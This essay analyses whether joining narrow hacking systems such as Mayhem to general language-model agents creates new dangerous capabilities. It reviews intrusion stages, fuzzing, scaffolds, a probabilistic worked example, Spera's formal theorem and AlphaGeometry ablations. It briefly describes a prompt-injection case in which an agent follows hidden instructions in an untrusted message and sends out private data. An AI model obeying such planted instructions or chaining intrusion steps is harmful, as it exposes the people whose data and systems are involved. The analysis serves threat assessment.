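# Capability composition: whether joining specialist autonomous agents to general AI models creates new dangerous capabilities

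## Narrow hacking systems, general models and agents

Capability composition means joining AI systems with different abilities into a single system. The safety concern is that the joined system might do something dangerous that none of its parts could do alone. Most of the evidence comes from computer hacking.

Suppose someone has a program that searches other software for security flaws. When run on the software of a hospital's mail server, it finds an input that crashes the server in a way an intruder could use. But it cannot work out that the server belongs to a hospital, where the patient records are, or which of forty crashes is worth pursuing. The same person also has a general-purpose AI model, which is trained on a broad range of text and code and can attempt many kinds of task. The model can read the hospital's public documents, draw up a plan and change it when a step fails, but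 it cannot reliably find a flaw that nobody has found before. Neither can get into the hospital's systems alone, but together they might, with the model picking the targets and the program supplying the flaws. There is now some evidence on whether such pairs can do more than their parts.

### Flaws, exploits and the stages of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces vulnerabilities to mistakes in design or programming, to intended features that an attacker can misuse, and to user errors, such as leaving a default password unchanged. An exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate tasks, and many vulnerabilities never yield an exploit.

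A zero-day is a software vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. The NCSC guide put the market price of zero-days in the hundreds of thousands of pounds. Once a flaw becomes public, other people build reusable attacks on it that anyone can download.

An intrusion usually involves more than getting into one machine. The attacker first surveys the target to learn what software it runs, who works there and what information its machines reveal. The attacker then gets in through a flaw in an exposed server or an email that tempts an employee into opening an attachment. The first account often has few permissions, so the attacker seeks higher ones, ideally an administrator's, and then moves to other machines, sometimes using the victim's own access rights without any exploit. Finally, the attacker carries out the intended harm, such as stealing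 records, diverting payments or wiping computers. The NCSC guide includes gaining permissions and moving between machines in its final stage, while MITRE, an American research organisation that keeps a catalogue of attackers' methods, lists them separately as "privilege escalation" and "lateral movement".

Finding flaws is one skill in this chain, and attackers don't always need it. A system that excels at finding zero-days adds little to an attack on a hospital that has not changed its passwords. According to the NCSC guide, attackers of every level tend to try off-the-shelf tools first, because so many organisations neglect the basics.

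### Mayhem and the Cyber Grand Challenge

The clearest example of a pure specialist comes from a hacking tournament for machines only, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held in Las Vegas in August 2016. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final, where their systems worked on unfamiliar software over an isolated network. The final ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, according to timestamps in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

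Mayhem's search for flaws relied heavily on fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly on altered inputs and keeping the ones that make it crash. Simonite describes a later example in *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare gave Mayhem some sample photos and a program that resizes images. Mayhem altered the photos into a mess of grey and black pixels, which crashed the program and exposed a bug that nobody had noticed.

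Fuzzing is fast but poor at finding failures that few inputs trigger. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, describe a small function that takes two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and fails only if *a* is not zero, *b* is zero and 2(*a* + *b*) − 4 = 0. Each number can take 2³² values, so there are about 18 billion billion pairs, and a tester drawing at random will almost certainly never hit a failing one.

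Symbolic execution uses algebra to find an input that causes a failure. The engine runs the function with the symbols *a* and *b* in place of numbers. At each branch ("is *a* zero?"), it splits in two and records the condition an input must meet to follow each side. When a path reaches a possible failure, the engine passes that path's conditions to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them. In the example, the solver returns *a* = 2, *b* = 0.

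Each branch can double the number of paths, and loops increase it further, so Baldoni and colleagues think exhaustive symbolic execution is unlikely to scale beyond small applications. Real programs also call the operating system, and the engine has to account for the effects of those calls. Creating a file, for instance, changes something outside the program that may affect the program later.

A fuzzer can speed up the exploration of paths, and a symbolic engine can supply the fuzzer with better starting inputs. Ognawala, Petrovska and Beckers (2017), in *An Exploratory Survey of Hybrid Testing Techniques Involving Symbolic Execution and Fuzzing*, reviewed 77 papers and thought that researchers had proposed very few hybrids of the two. Mayhem was one. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, an account by ForAllSecure's chief executive, credits fuzzing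 with the final discovery of 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution with 33%. He adds that the symbolic engine had often brought the search to a promising part of the code before the fuzzer took over. So this specialist system was itself a composition of two narrow parts. Brumley concludes that cooperating techniques will always outperform any single one, but his figures don't show this, because he gives no count for either technique working alone with the same computing time.

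Besides finding bugs, the machines wrote exploits that had to work against rivals' patched programs, rewrote their own programs to close the holes, and decided which patches to install, all without human help. Choosing patches took some judgement, because DARPA also scored whether a patched program still did its job and how much performance it had lost. Brumley explains that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might do better to leave the buggy original running unless an attack seemed likely. Mayhem also had to move computing power towards programs in which it kept finding bugs. An agent, in the usual sense, is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a human directing each one. Mayhem was a capable agent in this sense, and it contained no language model.

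Its limits showed within days, when it played by invitation in the annual contest for human teams at DEF CON, a hacking conference in the same city. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, had said that any finish except last would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last of 15, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555, though only about 1,300 behind the team above it. Brumley, who also mentored the winning human team, recalls that those players suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. He says the humans were better at abstraction, at sensing where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, whereas Mayhem searched only for the kinds of flaw that its developers had programmed it to find.

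*Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), by members of the group behind the third-place machine, Mechanical Phish, is more specific about what was missing. The machines in the final exploited only 20 of the contest's programs (out of 82 in one passage of the paper and 87 in another). Against human teams, the automated systems could not easily infer the purpose of certain applications, so they could not produce the inputs that would put those applications into an insecure state. In a hypothetical text game whose flaw appears only after the player wins a level, a person could reach the flaw by reading the rules and playing.

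The group then let its system assign small tasks to people with no hacking skill, many of them recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for piecework. The helpers supplied inputs that the automated search had not found, and the number of bugs found across 85 programs rose from 36 to 56. They contributed an ordinary understanding of how a program is meant to behave. This suggests that adding a language model to such a system could also help, since the model might plausibly contribute the same understanding.

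The contest was also much easier than working with real software. El-Faramawi and Maggiore note in *cb-multios*, their conversion of the contest programs for ordinary machines, that its purpose-built operating system, DECREE, had no threads, signals or shared memory, and only seven system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system). Programs could not open files, according to *What is DECREE?* (2016), a guide by the DEF CON contest's organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate. These limits removed many of the side effects that make symbolic execution hard on real software.

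Mayhem was also useful outside the contest. Brumley reports a study in which it checked 37,391 programs from Debian, a free operating system, and found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each. About 250 of them led to exploits that would open a command shell, from which an attacker could run further commands. But the contest did not test the other parts of an intrusion, such as deceiving employees, trying stolen passwords and finding a way through an unfamiliar company network. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues remark that the part of their own system that dealt with its surroundings had a very easy job in the tournament, and that real operations might demand something considerably more complex. A general model might be able to handle these other parts of an intrusion.

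### From a general model to an agent

A large language model, the most familiar kind of general-purpose model, takes in text and produces text. It can answer a question about how a certain mail server works, but it has no connection to the server and cannot try anything out. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hacking agents built on such models, lists some persistent weaknesses: a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its knowledge stops at a certain date, and it sometimes makes things up.

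A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold passes the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to scan a machine. The scaffold runs the scan and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then chooses another step, and the loop repeats until it reaches the goal or the budget runs out. The scaffold also converts scan results, program code and screenshots into a form the model can process, and stores findings that would otherwise drop out of the model's input.

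Scaffolding can greatly improve what a model achieves without changing the model itself. Xu and colleagues cite PentestGPT, a scaffold for security testing, as raising the number of completed tasks by 228.6%. The number more than tripled, so it must have started at less than a third of the tasks. Still, the increase is a reason to specify the scaffold when describing what a model can do.

### Four ways of joining the parts

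In the simplest arrangement, the model calls the specialist as a tool. For example, the scaffold's tools can include a fuzzer alongside a web browser and a network scanner. The model decides when to run the fuzzer, on which program, and how to interpret the crashes. Testers can measure what the fuzzer contributes by removing it and running the test again.

An orchestrator divides the work and directs other components that each carry out a series of actions. One surveys the target while another looks for flaws and another builds exploits. A narrow system can be the orchestrator, though people tend to imagine a general model in this role because of its breadth. Mechanical Phish, a narrow system, was the orchestrator when it gave tasks to people on Mechanical Turk, who supplied the general intelligence.

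Agents can also work as equals, without one directing the others. Each agent posts what it finds, such as a password or a map of part of the network, where the others can read and build on it. Mayhem's two search methods did something like this within a single system when they passed each other promising inputs. This sharing makes it hard to assign credit for a success, because an agent may have relied on a finding it could never have made itself.

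Finally, developers can train the specialist's skill into the general model itself. Xu and colleagues describe Hackphyr, which Rigaki and colleagues made by further training a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters, on a purpose-built security dataset. It runs on a single graphics processor, and in network intrusion scenarios it matched GPT-4 and beat GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old models. Hackphyr has no separate specialist to remove, so the only fair comparison is with the same model before the extra training. The skill is also harder to control, because a company can withhold a separate tool from its customers, but anyone who has the model's parameters has the skill too. Xu and colleagues point out that attackers may prefer models on their own machines because no provider keeps a log.

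### Why the question became pressing

For years after 2016 this was largely a matter for researchers, because general models were too weak to contribute much to the pairing. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, argued that this had changed. They wrote that agents could now link the stages of an operation and were far more capable than the machines of the Cyber Grand Challenge. Their evidence included DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge of August 2025, where seven teams found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. They also argued that agents could matter without outdoing human experts, because an advantage in speed, scale or scope would be enough. That may well be right, but it is an argument about more hacking and does not by itself establish a new kind. Schneier, Adkins and Evron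 call their forecasts speculation.

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. The timeline, they wrote, "is not years, it is months." They gave no measurements and acknowledged that the precautions they recommended were not new. Around the same time the US cyber defence agency, CISA, cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days, citing AI threats, as Satter (2026) reported in *Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*.

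Mythos, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic, was a development from that spring that bears directly on the hospital example. It can find vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on its own, according to a summary of an article by Schneier and Barath Raghavan from the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard. Schneier and Raghavan regard Mythos as the first of a series of incremental steps. But if a general model can find the flaws itself, it already has the ability the specialist was meant to supply, and connecting it to something like Mayhem might make it faster or cheaper, or might add nothing.

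## When a capability counts as new

Adding Mayhem might halve the cost of a break-in for an attacker who already has a model like Mythos. For an attacker with a weaker model, it might make a break-in possible for the first time. People call both results a "new capability", but an experiment that demonstrates one may provide no evidence about the other.

A capability is what a system can achieve at a stated success rate, given stated tools, access and budget. Saying that a model can break into a hospital's network means little without saying how often it succeeds, whether it starts with a stolen password, and whether each attempt costs ten dollars or ten thousand. If two testers leave out these conditions, they can agree about everything they observed and still disagree about whether a capability is new.

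### Four claims under one name

The most modest claim is that the combined system beats its best part. Testing this means running the combined system and each part on the same tasks. The gain over the best part is the combined system's success rate minus the best part's. Almost any combination would look good compared with its weaker part. For example, the pieceworkers who helped Mechanical Phish would presumably have found few bugs by themselves, so the fair comparison is with the machine working alone.

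But a combined system usually uses more resources than its best part, because it runs two programs instead of one and its orchestrator may try several routes before giving up. An equal-budget comparison gives the combination and its best part the same computing power, money or tokens (the word fragments by which companies measure language model use). For Mechanical Phish, this would mean estimating how many bugs the machine would have found alone if the helpers' wages had bought extra computing time instead. Sometimes the best part does as well as the combination when given the same budget. The danger is then just as real, because anyone with that budget can do the damage, but it comes from the budget and would exist even if nobody had joined the parts.

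One may also claim that the combination crosses a danger threshold that no part reaches alone. This requires setting the threshold first, for instance at a 10% chance of taking over a small company's network. If the best part succeeds 9% of the time, a gain of two percentage points is enough to support the claim, but if it succeeds 15% of the time, even a gain of fifty points is not, because that part already exceeds the threshold.

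The strongest claim is that the combination can do a kind of task that no part can do alone, however much time or money the part gets. This is hard to establish, partly because a component that never succeeded in a test may still succeed occasionally. Whether the claim holds also depends on how one describes the task, since a narrow enough description makes almost every combination count as new. For example, a combination may be the first system to get into a network through an unknown flaw in a mail server, but if the task is just "getting into a network", intruders with stolen passwords have always done it.

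Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support another. A combination might do something that none of its parts can do, but only once in a thousand attempts. That capability is new in kind but may still be below any sensible danger threshold. Or a combination might cross a threshold by so little that its best part would have crossed it too with slightly more spending.

### A worked example with five stages

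Suppose a hypothetical intrusion has five stages, all of which must succeed, and the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. The chance of completing the intrusion is then the product of the chances of success at each stage.

A specialist succeeds at its own stage, finding and exploiting a flaw, 90% of the time, and at each of the other four stages 10% of the time. A general model succeeds at each of those four 80% of the time, but at the specialist's stage only 5% of the time. Working alone, they complete the intrusion with these probabilities:

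- Specialist: 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009, or about 0.009%
- General model: 0.8⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.02, or about 2%

If the parts work together, and each stage goes to whichever part is better at it, the chance is 0.8⁴ × 0.9, or about 37%. The gain over the best part alone is about 35 percentage points.

Now suppose a better general model also reaches 80% at the specialist's stage. It completes the intrusion alone with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The specialist is still slightly better at its own stage, so the pair stays at 37%. The specialist is as good as before, but it now adds only 4 percentage points. If *g* is the general model's success rate at the specialist's stage, the gain is 0.8⁴ × (0.9 − *g*), which shrinks as *g* rises and reaches zero at 0.9.

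| General model's success at the specialist's stage | General model alone | With the specialist | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 36.9% | 34.8 |
| 30% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 24.6 |
| 50% | 20.5% | 36.9% | 16.4 |
| 80% | 32.8% | 36.9% | 4.1 |
| 90% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 0 |

An experimenter who measures the gain with one general model therefore learns little about the gain with its successor.

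An equal-budget comparison could change the picture even for the weaker general model. It would take 23 independent attempts to match the pair's single attempt, so if running the specialist costs as much as 22 extra runs of the model, the pair has no advantage. The model could also repeat only the stage it is bad at, and 45 tries at that stage would bring it up to the specialist's 90%. (This assumes that failed attempts don't alert the defenders.)

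However, this arithmetic depends on what the 5% means. If the model has a one-in-twenty chance against every target, repeating the attempt works. If it always succeeds against one target in twenty and never against the rest, repeating the attempt cannot raise its overall success rate above 5%, and a larger budget cannot replace the specialist. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so testers have to run the model many times against the same target to tell them apart.

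Whether a pair crosses a danger threshold that neither part crosses alone depends heavily on where the threshold is set. At 10%, the pair with the weaker general model crosses it although neither part does, whereas the better general model crosses it alone. At 35%, the better general model falls short with 33% and the pair that includes it crosses with 37%, so a gain of 4 points would count as a new danger. At 50%, nothing in the example crosses.

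The general model also succeeds alone in 2% of attempts, so the pair isn't doing something that the model never does. But a tester who gave the weaker general model 20 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no success, and might well report that the pair had done something impossible for its parts. Even with 100 attempts, the chance of seeing no success would be one in eight.

The stages of a real intrusion are unlikely to be independent, because a badly run network tends to be weak in several places at once. This raises the chance of getting through every stage. If the general model always succeeded or failed together at the four stages it is good at, it would get through all four 80% of the time instead of 41%, and the pair would complete the intrusion 72% of the time.

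The example also assumes that hand-overs between the two parts never fail, which seems optimistic. The specialist may produce a crash that the model cannot use to gain access, or the model may point the specialist at the wrong program. With the better general model, the pair would do worse than the model alone if more than one hand-over in nine failed.

Finally, the multiplication assumes that every attack goes through the same five stages, but an attacker who already has an administrator's password can skip some of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar objection to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors for every AI catastrophe, arguing that this would obscure important differences between the ways such a catastrophe could happen.

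### Larger models and hidden abilities

Researchers also call an ability "emergent" when a larger version of a model, trained with more data and computing power, succeeds at something that smaller versions almost always failed at. This kind of emergence comes from changing a single system, whereas composition changes only how existing systems are connected.

A capability gained by joining systems is easy to confuse with one gained by improving a single model, because both can look sudden. Suppose a single model's success rate at each of the five stages of an intrusion improves from 50% to 90%. Its chance of completing the intrusion rises from 3% to 59%. A tester who scored only completed intrusions would see an ability appear almost from nothing, even though the model's success rate at each stage less than doubled and nobody connected it to another system.

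A latent ability is one that a model already has but doesn't display until someone prompts it well or gives it suitable tools. The gains from the PentestGPT scaffold are an example. Latent abilities can make a combination look better than it is. Suppose the 5% in the example came from a careless prompt, and a better prompt brings the same model to 80%. A tester who compares the pair with the badly prompted model will report a gain of 35 points, though the specialist contributed only 4 of them and the general model could have supplied the other 31 by itself.

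This mistake is easy to make because people who build a combined system may spend months refining its prompts and tools, then compare it with its best part running on default settings. A fair test gives the best part the same care and tools, apart from the specialist. Testers can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time: the size of the model, the way they prompt it, or its connection to the specialist. The explanations are harder to separate when developers train the specialist's skill into the general model, as with Hackphyr, because the connection is then itself a change to the model.

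### Spera's formal account

Spera (2026) formalizes the most ambitious claim mathematically in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The paper is about conjunctive capabilities, which require two or more other capabilities to be present together.

Spera represents each capability as a node in a diagram. In an ordinary directed graph, an arrow from one node to another means that having the first capability is enough to get the second, so an arrow cannot represent a capability that needs two others at once. Spera therefore uses a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several nodes. Each arrow is a rule with a set of inputs *S* and a set of outputs *T*. A system that has every capability in *S* gains every capability in *T*, but the rule does nothing if any input is missing.

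The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything that a system starting with *A* can eventually reach. A computer can find it by applying every rule whose inputs are all present, adding the outputs, and repeating until nothing new appears. It can do this quickly by keeping a count of each rule's missing inputs and applying the rule when the count reaches zero.

Spera's running example is an agent that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the customer's request and looking up the customer's profile. Understanding the request unlocks flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The two searches and the profile together unlock price comparison. Price comparison is enough to book a hotel, but booking a flight also requires the visa check. Over five rounds, the set grows from 2 capabilities to 5, 6, 8, 11 and finally 12. The last is a discounted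 package that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance.

Safety is defined relative to a list of forbidden capabilities, *F*. A set *A* is safe if its closure contains none of them, that is, if cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅. The safe region is the collection of all safe sets. The theorem is that the union of two sets in the safe region can be outside it.

The proof needs three nodes, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. A system with only *u*₁ cannot use the rule, so its closure is {*u*₁} and it is safe. A system with only *u*₂ is safe for the same reason. Together the two systems have both inputs, so they reach *f*. In the hospital example, *u*₁ could be a working exploit for a certain kind of mail server, *u*₂ the knowledge of which server the hospital uses and what can be reached from it, and *f* access to the patient records.

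This cannot happen in an ordinary graph, where each arrow needs only one input. If two systems can reach something together in such a graph, at least one of them could already reach it alone. The theorem is therefore an obvious worry for anyone who certifies a system's parts one at a time.

### How often ordinary tasks need capabilities together

Spera also tried to measure how common such rules are in practice, using 900 trajectories (records of the steps an AI agent took with its tools) from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. Of these, 383 (42.6%) contained at least one step that needed two or more capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

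The tasks were benign, and the study found that ordinary work often involves steps with several requirements. This isn't very surprising, since comparing the cost of whole trips takes both flight and hotel prices. The finding doesn't measure how often two harmless systems become harmful together. Spera makes the same reservation, writing that the results don't show that any particular safety incident occurred in a working system.

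The count is also uncertain. An automatic rule identified the joint dependencies, and human annotators agreed well with one another on a 10% sample (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Spera acknowledges that the rule might systematically overcount or undercount, and one team processed both benchmarks the same way. Checks on two more benchmarks, AgentBench and Gorilla, were still pending in the paper's second version.

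The source of the number is also unclear. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), gives the same 42.6%, with the same margin of error, but attributes it to customer sessions in a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities, which doesn't match the description of two public benchmarks. A third paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), has a telecommunications case study, so the two datasets may have been mixed up. The figure deserves little weight until someone clears this up.

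On the trajectories with joint dependencies, a planner that follows a fixed sequence of steps broke a joint requirement 38.2% of the time, for instance by booking a flight without the visa check. Booking a flight too early is a planning mistake, and the result need not be forbidden, yet the follow-up describes each such error as two individually safe sets whose union reaches something forbidden. Spera's own planner made no such errors, which the paper correctly presents as a consequence of how the planner works, not as an experimental discovery.

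### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is true, but it establishes much less than its name suggests. Spera presents it as the first formal proof of a concern that earlier writers on AI safety had raised informally, but the proof is elementary and nothing in it is specific to AI. The follow-up shows that the framework is equivalent to the most basic form of Datalog, a logical language for querying databases, and that the theorem is the case of a single rule, "if *p*₁ and *p*₂, then *q*". Spera concludes that "any system with conjunctive rules will exhibit non-compositional safety."

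Computer security specialists have long known that permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A bank, for example, may forbid the employee who enters a payment from also approving it, because someone with both permissions could steal money. The theorem shows that dangerous combinations are logically possible, which few people doubted. Which real combinations are dangerous, and by how much, is still an open question.

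The account is poorly suited to that question because it treats a capability as either present or absent. Applying it to the five-stage example requires choosing a success rate that counts as having a capability. With a cut-off of 50%, the weaker general model has four of the five capabilities and the specialist has the missing one, so together they can reach something that neither can reach alone. With a cut-off of 5%, the general model already has all five and the specialist adds nothing. The better general model has all five even at the 50% cut-off, so the intrusion counts as reachable under the rule, although the model completes it only 33% of the time.

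The framework can account for chance in a limited way. The first version of Spera's paper has an extension in which each rule works only with a certain probability. But according to the follow-up, its equivalence with Datalog doesn't directly capture capabilities that are probabilistic, can be revoked, or depend on context for their meaning.

*Unsafe Only in Combination*, a paper on language-model agents that use tools, treats the danger as a matter of degree. In one case, an agent can read untrusted messages, look up private data and send information out. Each ability is useful by itself, but an agent with all three might follow instructions hidden in a message and send the private data to a stranger. The paper estimates how far the combined risk of such abilities exceeds the sum of their separate risks, which it calls "superadditive" risk. This standard is stricter than requiring a combination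 to outperform its best component. If two components each succeed 30% of the time alone and 50% together, the combination beats the better one by 20 percentage points but falls short of their 60% sum.

Working with sets has other limitations. A thousand identical agents have the same set of capabilities as one, so this account cannot represent a danger that comes from a thousand agents trying a thousand targets, or sharing a task too long for any one of them, unless it counts the number of agents as a capability. A larger set also always reaches at least as much as a smaller one, so the account cannot represent a combination that does worse than its best part, as the five-stage pair did when its hand-overs failed too often.

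Perhaps the most important limitation is that someone must already know the rules. An analyst can use the closure of a set to work out what follows from a given list of combinations, but the combinations people fear most are those nobody has thought to list. If nobody knows that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*, the rule is missing from the diagram and the union looks safe.

In principle, an observer could learn the rules by watching what systems do. The abstract of Spera's paper gives a bound on how many trajectories would be enough. The bound grows as *n*²ᵏ/ε, where *n* is the number of capabilities, *k* the largest number of inputs to a rule and ε the tolerated error. With 20 capabilities and rules of up to five inputs, *n*²ᵏ alone is about 10 trillion. The paper's second version lists this kind of result among the open problems, although the bound still appears in the abstract. Even if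 the bound holds, an observer could learn a dangerous rule this way only from trajectories in which the rule took effect.

### Errors in the mathematics

The paper's central example also contradicts Spera's claim that closure gain is submodular. A submodular gain has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a capability to a large set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set within it. In the proof's three-node example, adding either *u*₁ or *u*₂ alone to the empty set gives a closure of size 1. Adding both gives a closure of size 3, because together they also yield *f*. So *u*₂ adds 1 to the empty set but 2 to the set that already contains *u*₁.

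The proof wrongly relies on a textbook theorem, which Spera takes to cover the size of the closure in any system of this kind. The theorem does apply to an ordinary graph, where the closure of a union is the union of the closures and any overlap makes the total smaller. But joint dangers cannot arise in an ordinary graph. The second version of the paper repeats the claim.

This matters in practice because Spera uses the claim to support a simple method, which repeatedly adds whichever capability brings the largest immediate gain and supposedly achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose a system can add two capabilities, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ each bring only themselves but together unlock 100 more. Two other candidates each bring themselves and one further capability. The method picks those two and ends with 4 capabilities, when the best choice would have given 102. An analyst who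 used it to look for powerful additions would miss the pairs that matter only in combination.

Spera also claims that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a set of capabilities is a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. Nobody knows a fast general method for coNP-complete problems. The claim also appears to be wrong, because one can compute the closure of the set and then the closure with each capability left out in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes 11 runs of a fast procedure. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take much longer because there can be so many of them. If a forbidden capability has 20 requirements and there are two ways to meet each one, there are more than a million.

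None of these errors affects the three-node proof, but in the follow-up's own example of two safe agents that become unsafe together, one agent is already unsafe alone. According to Spera, a billing agent and a payment agent are each safe alone, but together they have capabilities *c*₃ and *c*₁₀, which give a capability that the payment-card industry's security standard forbids. But the payment agent starts with *c*₁ as well as *c*₁₀, and by another rule in the same appendix, *c*₁ gives *c*₃. The payment agent can therefore reach the forbidden capability without the billing agent.

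## Combinations in games, mathematics and laboratory science

Spera's account only works when someone already has the list of rules. Plane geometry has one, so it is a good place to measure what each part of a combination contributes. AlphaGeometry, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, joins a language model to a deduction engine. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. They also tested versions with a part removed or replaced.

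### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

The engine computes a closure in Spera's sense, with geometric facts in place of capabilities. It stops when it reaches the statement it has to prove or can derive no new facts. A second component handles the algebra of angles, ratios and distances.

The engine cannot add a point that the problem doesn't mention, and many proofs need one. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*. Adding *D*, the midpoint of *BC*, splits the triangle into two smaller ones whose sides match, so the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. But one could add infinitely many points, and most would not help with the proof.

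When the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests a new point in one sentence, and the engine runs again with the added facts. The two take turns until they find a proof or reach a limit on rounds. A bad suggestion wastes some computing time but shouldn't produce a false proof, because the engine does all the deduction.

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
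| Engine with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry solved 11 more problems than the 14 its engine solved alone, a gain of about 37 percentage points. This is the gain over the system's best component only if the trained language model couldn't solve more than 14 by itself, and the comparison doesn't include that model alone.

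Extra computing power doesn't seem to explain the gain. Trinh and colleagues gave the version with hand-written rules 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing budget, and it solved seven fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. With less than 2% of its usual search budget, AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems.

However, the language model in AlphaGeometry is a second specialist, not a general-purpose model. Trinh and colleagues trained it from scratch on about 100 million machine-generated theorems and proofs, then trained it further on the 9 million or so that involved adding points. The closest match in the table to the hospital example is the engine with GPT-4, which solved just one more problem than the engine alone. GPT-4 was the broadest component in the comparison, but it contributed almost nothing because it was poor at adding points, the one ability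 the engine lacked.

### Better engines narrow the gap

Other researchers soon found that systems without a language model could do better than they had in the original comparison. There, Wu's method, a 1970s technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations, had solved ten of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) revisited it and came within four problems of AlphaGeometry's total using only symbolic methods. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27, because Wu's method solved some problems that AlphaGeometry had not.

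A later result casts more doubt on whether the language model was essential. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a faster engine, which averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's engine on the same machine. When they added points at random, it solved 25 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry had claimed, and they report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. When they instead used simple preferences, such as favouring a point where three lines meet, it solved 28. Their system uses no neural network and runs on ordinary processors.

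If random guessing can replace the language model once the engine is fast enough, much of the original gain was due to the engine being slow and the hand-written rules crude. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaGeometry, because Duan and colleagues designed their method when the 30 problems had been public for almost two years. The test is also small enough that a difference of one or two problems could be luck. Duan and colleagues consider most of the problems relatively easy for an olympiad.

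Learned guidance still seems to help with the hardest problems. TongGeometry, the system in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), solved all 30, and its learned judgment of which lines of search were promising was instrumental in solving the two most difficult. Its engine alone performed nearly as well as AlphaGeometry. An improved AlphaGeometry also solved all 30, and 42 of the 50 problems in a fuller set covering 2000 to 2024, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). The combination is still partly limited by what its specialist engine lacks. Two of the problems it missed call for techniques such as inversion, which nobody had built into the engine. In theory a longer proof could do without them, but the search would take more time and more added points.

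### Olympiad mathematics without the engine

Google DeepMind entered two specialist systems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that the team gave geometry questions to AlphaGeometry 2 because gaps in Lean's library made many of them impractical even to state. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score. Human experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the computation took two to three days.

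A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points without the specialist systems. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session. Luong and Lockhart (2025) disclose in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that this version had extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions to consult and some hints about olympiad problems. It also explored several lines of argument in parallel. OpenAI claimed a gold-level score too, and Alexander Wei, one of its researchers, said that its model had used "no tools or internet". According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI also said that the model was not specific to the olympiad.

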